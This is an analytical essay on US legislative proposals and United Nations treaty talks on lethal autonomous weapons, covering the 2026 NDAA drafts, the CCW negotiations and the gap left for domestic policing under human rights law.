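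Gillibrand's ban would apply everywhere, including the United States. If Congress passed it, the Army could not send robots that choose human targets by themselves into Los Angeles, for example. It could still send armed robots aimed by soldiers, subject to the Posse Comitatus Act, but a large deployment would need many willing operators.

Schiff's bill would offer less protection. Autonomous weapons would need new approval if their operating environment changed materially, such as from a battlefield to an American street, but the same officials who review them now could grant it. His bill also requires the full review for automatic defences in densely populated areas, to show that they can distinguish military targets from civilians. That would be a sensible rule for an anti-drone gun near an American airport.

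Both bills bind the Pentagon but not the immigration agency, the FBI or the police. If the Department of Homeland Security bought its own armed robots from a company, neither bill's weapons rules would apply to them.

Congress has considered proper domestic bans before. In February 2013, Ted Poe, a Texas Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Privacy Act in the House. It would have required warrants for much police surveillance by drone and barred the police from arming drones, whether a person or software fired the weapon. The bill covered only aircraft, which made sense when few police departments could have imagined buying a walking robot. It died without a floor vote.

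A month later Senator Rand Paul spoke for nearly 13 hours to delay a vote on a new CIA director. He wanted the Obama administration to rule out killing Americans at home with drones. Attorney General Eric Holder had written that he could imagine the president ordering military force inside the country after an attack like Pearl Harbor. After the speech, Holder wrote that the president had no authority to use an armed drone against an American on American soil who was "not engaged in combat".

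Paul and Ted Cruz also introduced a bill to bar the federal government from killing a US citizen in the United States with a drone, unless that person posed an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Like the House bill, it did not become law.

The two bills from 2013 complement those from 2026. Poe and Lofgren's bill covered the police, and Paul and Cruz's covered every federal agency, but neither covered ground robots. The 2026 bills cover ground robots and include much more on software, but leave out the police and most federal agencies. A domestic ban could combine the geographical limit in the 2013 bills with the definition of an autonomous weapon in the 2026 bills. It would also need to protect everyone in the country, not only citizens as Paul and Cruz's bill did.

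### The Senate committee's text

Liang reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the Coons-Reed proposal into the committee's draft NDAA, along with large parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Cronkite News (2026), an Arizona news service, described Kelly's contribution as a way to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The committee approved the defence bill 18 to nine, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

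The draft repeats the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It defines what this requires more precisely than Directive 3000.09 does. A human must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control if something goes wrong. The weapon must send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and the Pentagon must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

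Investigators could use the records after a mistaken killing to check whether the software had misread a scene or followed a bad instruction, although the public might never see the results. A separate repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than deaths, and aviation regulators have long used them to find faults before a crash.

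The committee also wanted to put the existing senior review into law and have the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The director's office may struggle to do this, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would not ban it from choosing nuclear targets.

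The draft 2027 defence bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. Wide use is compatible with human control, since a weapon that soldiers can understand and stop is also more useful to them. But if the bill became law, a defence secretary could cite it to justify either buying robots quickly or testing them thoroughly.

Other parts of the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), may also matter at home. Section 322 concerns using uncrewed systems in the security of military installations, many of which are next to American towns. Section 1005 is titled "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security", which includes the immigration agency. A broad prohibition could stop the Army from lending robots to immigration officers. But the section appears among budget provisions, so it may restrict only money.

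### A command for robots

Section 917 would establish a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to Liang, the command would prepare robot forces, train them jointly, write doctrine, make different machines work together, and use them in operations through other commands. The proposal overlaps heavily with Hegseth's later plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, although the secretary and the senators could still disagree about the new command's powers.

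A single command could set common standards, train operators properly and spot the same fault in several services' robots. At present, a lesson the Army learns from a software failure may not reach the Marines. But a single command would also put many of the country's military robots, and the people who know how to run them, under one four-star officer, the kind of concentrated control that Forethought warns against.

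Congress could get most of the benefits while limiting that risk. It could let the new command train crews and write standards but leave the robots with the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. It could also require approval from outside the command before anyone used the robots inside the United States.

### The House bill and the December texts

The House wrote its own bill, H.R. 8800. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee praised the committee's version for helping the services field new equipment faster while Congress kept its oversight (*House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version was still the one from its committee.

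On 8 December both chambers released new versions. They would authorise about $1.14 trillion, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither version was law yet, because both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it.

It is unclear which of the Senate committee's AI rules survived. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research, with sections on autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. None of their section titles mentions human judgment over the use of force, but such rules could appear in a later title. The previous year's NDAA put its AI steering committee in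 section 1535, as LawAI notes, and its provision on autonomous weapons waivers in section 1061.

The June text is therefore evidence of what a Republican-led committee was willing to accept, but it is not law. If negotiators dropped the AI rules, the senators would have to start again, because all their stand-alone bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Twenty robots and a sergeant

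The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" can permit an attack like the following. Suppose an American battalion is fighting in a foreign town. Drone footage suggests that civilians have left four blocks, and the battalion commander sends in 20 robot dogs with rifles from midnight until 3 a.m. The robots are programmed to shoot anyone carrying a rifle or a rocket launcher. Engineers have tested the software, and lawyers have approved the plan. A sergeant watches the 20 video feeds and can stop every robot with one button.

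The Pentagon could reasonably argue that this meets the standard in Directive 3000.09, because the commander judged where, when and against whom to use force, and the sergeant can intervene. The robots would also seem to meet the Senate committee's additional requirements if they kept records and the sergeant could take manual control.

Gillibrand's bill would forbid the same operation, because the robots select and shoot individuals without further human action and the bill's exception for supervised weapons covers only attacks on equipment. If the defense secretary asked Congress to allow the robots, his request would have to describe the appropriate human judgment "even if the system operates autonomously during the engagement phase". Even the strictest of the bills therefore treats human judgment as compatible with a machine that fires by itself, so it needs a separate ban to forbid the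 robots.

The sergeant's supervision may offer little protection. A man who picked up a rifle to surrender it, for example, would depend mainly on the software. If the sergeant looks at each feed for one second in turn, and a robot fires three seconds after it detects a rifle, the sergeant has about a 15% chance of looking at the right feed in time. An alarm would help, but not if several robots found targets at once.

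Under Schiff's bill, the operation could probably go ahead after a senior review, and the commander would be accountable for every shot. If jamming cut the robots' link to the sergeant, they would have to stop choosing new targets, unless "anyone with a rifle" counted as a target selected in advance.

### Why put the rules into law

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for the 2027 NDAA to include strong limits to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The best argument for legislation is that a defense secretary can change a directive but not a statute. President Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 supports this argument. If Congress enacted the committee's text, the new directive could not abolish the senior review.

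The protection would be incomplete, because the committee's draft requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", among other rules, and the Pentagon could still rewrite that policy. Nobody has tested in court how much judgment is "appropriate", and judges are reluctant to second-guess military decisions. Congress would probably have to enforce the law itself, through hearings and control of the budget.

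The Pentagon says it already follows the law. If so, putting its current rules into a statute should add little burden today. The burden might grow later, because Congress is slower than the Pentagon to correct a rule that turns out to be dangerous or impractical. But the Pentagon's assurances are less convincing because a congressional watchdog found in October that its AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely.

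Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but argued that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. The raid by 20 robots supports the narrower criticism that the committee's text regulates autonomous killing but forbids no particular case of it, apart from nuclear weapons. Its supporters could answer that records and tests would prevent more deaths than a ban that the Republican majority would never have accepted. That is a fair defence of the compromise, but it gives no reason to leave out a rule for American streets, where the military case for such robots is much weaker.

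The opposite fear is that strict limits would help China. Even Slotkin's summary opens with a call for the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale" to remain the most powerful military force in the world. This objection applies most to Gillibrand's bill because it would restrict development as well as use. American engineers might learn less about autonomous weapons than Chinese engineers, and a weapon that Congress approved in a crisis could take years to build. Schiff's rule on lost communications could also leave American robots idle under heavy jamming while Chinese ones kept fighting.

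These serious objections to a worldwide ban hardly apply to a ban on using autonomous weapons against people inside the United States, because the Pentagon could still develop the weapons, test them on its own ranges and send them to defend Taiwan. The objections would apply mainly during a foreign invasion, and Congress could write the ban to allow the weapons' use in that case, but only after it had voted that an invasion was under way.

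## The United Nations talks and the gap for policing

An act of Congress would bind only the United States, while a treaty could bind many countries. Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or that soldiers cannot aim reliably at lawful targets. Separate agreements under the treaty, called protocols, cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol could forbid robots to choose human targets in war, but police could still use the same robots at home unless the drafters extended the ban to policing.

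### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

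The experts agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reported that the text defined these weapons and was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who supports binding rules, called the text heavily watered down. Both descriptions may be fair, because a shared definition is useful after twelve years of talks but does not by itself restrict the weapons.

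A majority is enough to pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first won 152 votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to three, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to six. The United States voted against it after supporting the two earlier resolutions. In autumn 2026 a similar resolution won 163 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions express concern and encourage talks, so states that vote for them do not necessarily support a ban.

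### Ban some weapons and restrict the rest

Most governments that want a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended this approach in May 2021. It explains the legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

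The Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, which probably includes many that rely on machine learning. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. This matters less if the weapon attacks only warships or radars, which are military objects by nature, than if it attacks soldiers, who may surrender or collapse from a wound after it is activated but before it fires.

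The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is the closest precedent. A mine that explodes when someone steps on it is a crude autonomous weapon, because its victim sets it off. Most countries agreed to the ban, which left anti-vehicle mines legal.

Under the Red Cross plan, armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, with limits on the duration, area and number of strikes. No civilians could be present. A human would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

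A warship could therefore keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. The 20 rifle-carrying robot dogs in the earlier example would be illegal even with a sergeant watching, much as they would be under Senator Gillibrand's bill. The rule about civilians goes too far if read strictly, because it could forbid an automatic missile defence meant to protect the civilians in a city. The May 2025 draft from Geneva did not go as far as the Red Cross and contained no general ban on targeting people.

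### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in November 2026 for the review conference they hold about every five years. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

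Those 98 states were about three-quarters of the membership, but they needed every member to agree. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. According to Løvold, supporters then gave up one element after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

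The final text asks the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described this as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. This overstates the commitment, since any member can still block the result or insist that it be voluntary.

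Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but JURIST reported that the Red Cross regretted it. Thöni has a point, because the experts may now draft an instrument instead of only its elements. Still, in October 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to finish a treaty by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Governments will miss that deadline without having begun formal negotiations.

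### Why some governments object

Russia argues that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The first claim is partly right. A commander who releases a robot that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, and the Red Cross agrees that existing rules prohibit some autonomous weapons. But governments disagree about what those rules require of a machine, and a treaty could settle the disagreement before a war.

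The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian deaths, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. That could be true of some weapons, such as a missile that can distinguish a tank from a bus. The argument is weaker for machines that select people as targets, because whether someone may lawfully be attacked often depends on what they are doing.

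India voted against the first General Assembly resolution, partly because it feared that a second set of talks in New York would undermine those in Geneva. China takes a middle position. In a 2022 paper it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as machines that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a machine, and a robot with an off-switch would not fit the description.

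Governments also worry that their rivals would cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but a robot's software settings are much harder to check. This is a serious problem for any treaty, although one might still work without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such a weapon on a large scale.

### Why riots fall outside the convention

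The CCW applies to armed conflicts. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A protocol on autonomous weapons would have the same limit unless its drafters wrote a different one.

The limit depends on the situation, so it would exclude soldiers as well as police when there is no armed conflict. The deployment of troops to Los Angeles in 2025 was not an armed conflict, so a standard CCW protocol would not have applied even if the troops had brought robots that chose their own targets. It also would not have applied to any robots sent to close South Korea's parliament in December 2024. The treaty would therefore not apply in the early hours of a coup, before any sustained fighting, when robots might help the plotters most.

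The gap exists because diplomats and military lawyers, who work mainly with the law of war, dominate the Geneva talks. The Red Cross's legal paper also excludes law enforcement use, "whether during or outside an armed conflict", although it acknowledges that such use raises separate issues.

A protocol that banned production could still affect police indirectly, since they could not buy weapons that no one was allowed to make. But the protocol on blinding lasers bans only their use and transfer. If a protocol on autonomous weapons had the same limits, a country could build robots for its own police without breaking the agreement.

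### The tear gas precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best-known example of a treaty that forbids a weapon in war and allows it in policing. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and not to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare". The convention defines these agents as chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. But it lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control" as a permitted purpose, so police may fire tear gas at a crowd.

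In November 2024 the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. It did not say who had used the grenade. The convention prohibits soldiers from using CS to drive enemy troops into the open, but allows riot police in Moscow or Kyiv to use it.

This odd result arises because tear gas creates two dangers in war that normally don't exist at a protest. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and they may respond with something deadlier. Tear gas can also force people out of shelter so that artillery can kill them. At a protest, the alternative to tear gas may be batons or bullets.

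The exception has caused disputes because the convention does not define law enforcement. In October 2002 Chechen militants held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and more than 120 hostages died, mostly from its effects. Governments argued about whether the exception covered such drugs. The convention's members did not settle the question until December 2021, 19 years after the siege, when they decided by 85 votes to ten that spraying them was not consistent with law enforcement.

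Diplomats might copy the exception to win support from governments that want to remain free to use autonomous weapons at home. But the reasons for it do not apply to robots that choose human targets. Tear gas is more dangerous in war than in policing because of how an enemy army may respond. Autonomous weapons are easier to justify in war because police rarely face jamming or incoming missiles.

### The human rights argument

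Human rights law applies in peace and war, so it can cover uses of these weapons that the law of war does not. Just before the Geneva talks began, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the first detailed assessment of autonomous weapons in law enforcement (Human Rights Watch, 2014). *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by the same two organisations, expands the argument and calls for a treaty that covers policing.

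Under the right to life, police force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles limit firearms mainly to self-defence or the defence of others against "the imminent threat of death or serious injury". Police may also use them to prevent an especially serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger. All these uses are allowed only when less extreme means are insufficient. A robot would have to make these judgments about a person who might be behaving strangely because the orders came from a robot.

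Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever judge confrontations as well as people. Similar predictions have proved wrong in other fields, and the report's claim that there was "little prospect" of a machine defusing a standoff looks weaker now that AI models can hold long, responsive conversations. But nobody has shown that an armed robot can judge real confrontations reliably. The report describes one test in which an AI model misjudged someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, and more data only made the model more confident that the wheelchair should be moving forwards.

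The report also argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, so killing by machine violates human dignity even if the machine never makes a mistake. But if robots shot half as many innocent people as officers did, many people would care more about the lives saved than about this objection.

The right to peaceful assembly is the strongest reason for a ban to cover police. Peaceful protesters may wear helmets and gas masks, carry mock weapons, or push back when someone attacks them, and software could easily mistake them for violent ones. Even if the software were accurate, people might stay home if they knew armed machines would be watching. The report quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom used it.

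In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said fully autonomous lethal weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The United States has been a party to the treaty since 1992. The committee's interpretations are influential but do not bind governments, and this one mentions only lethal force.

The argument about privacy is less convincing. Human Rights Watch expects developers to need mass surveillance to train AI weapons. That is plausible for a system that looks for named people, but a company could use actors and simulated scenes to teach a robot to recognise a raised gun. The use of surveillance to choose targets is a stronger concern. According to the report, authorities have used drones to record and profile protesters in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

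Victims also have a right to a remedy, which includes prosecution for serious violations and some form of reparation. A police chief or commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. If nobody could have foreseen what a robot would do, no one may be responsible under this rule. Robert Sparrow warned of the same problem in war. A government could partly solve this problem by agreeing to compensate anyone its robots wrongly injured, without proof of fault, though there might still be no trial.

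### Drones at Shambhu and gun turrets in the West Bank

In February 2024 thousands of Indian farmers set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Police in the state of Haryana stopped them at Shambhu, on the border with Punjab, and used remotely controlled drones to drop tear gas, a less-lethal weapon, on them. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the propellers. Officials in Punjab complained that Haryana's drones had crossed into their state.

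The Israeli army has installed remotely operated gun turrets in the West Bank, including one in Hebron and a pair on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that they could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. Software helped track targets, but soldiers operated the guns. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said a person chose the targets and the ammunition. Israel said the technology protected lives on both sides, since soldiers could stay out of reach of stones and firebombs.

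A standard CCW protocol could apply to the turrets in the West Bank even when soldiers use them for policing, because the convention covers military occupation and most governments consider the West Bank occupied. It would not apply at Shambhu, where there was no armed conflict. But a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped either operation, because people decided when to fire. The turrets would need less change to become autonomous, since their software already tracks people and would only have to decide when to fire.

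### Writing police into a treaty

Diplomats who want to close the gap could copy the 1997 treaty on landmines. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the treaty makes no exception for police. The table shows the effect of three models, assuming that each bans autonomous weapons that target people.

| Model for the treaty | Where the ban applies | Robot that chooses people to shoot in a war | The same robot used by police at a protest |
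|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CCW protocol | Armed conflicts, but not riots | Banned | Not covered |
| Tear gas rule | Warfare, with an exception for law enforcement | Banned | Expressly allowed |
| Landmine treaty | All circumstances | Banned | Banned |

An express exception for policing would probably be worse for people at a protest than no mention of policing at all, because a government could cite the exception as international approval. Human Rights Watch recommends rules that cover "the use of force" in both war and policing.

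The negotiators could do this within the CCW, since the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own scope. To cover stun guns and pepper spray, they would also have to drop the word "lethal", which appears in the expert group's title. Both changes are unlikely because decisions require consensus, and governments that refuse to negotiate limits on their armies would probably reject limits on their police too.

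Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate it outside the CCW talks in Geneva. Canada and other governments did this with the landmine treaty after CCW talks had produced only restrictions. In 2013 the General Assembly adopted a treaty on the arms trade by vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Bonnie Docherty, the 2025 report's lead author, wants a forum that decides by voting, according to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

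The most important countries may not join a treaty made that way. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and five European countries that feared Russia decided in 2025 to leave it. The same could happen to a treaty on autonomous weapons, but a country that refused every limit on its armed forces abroad could still accept rules on its police.
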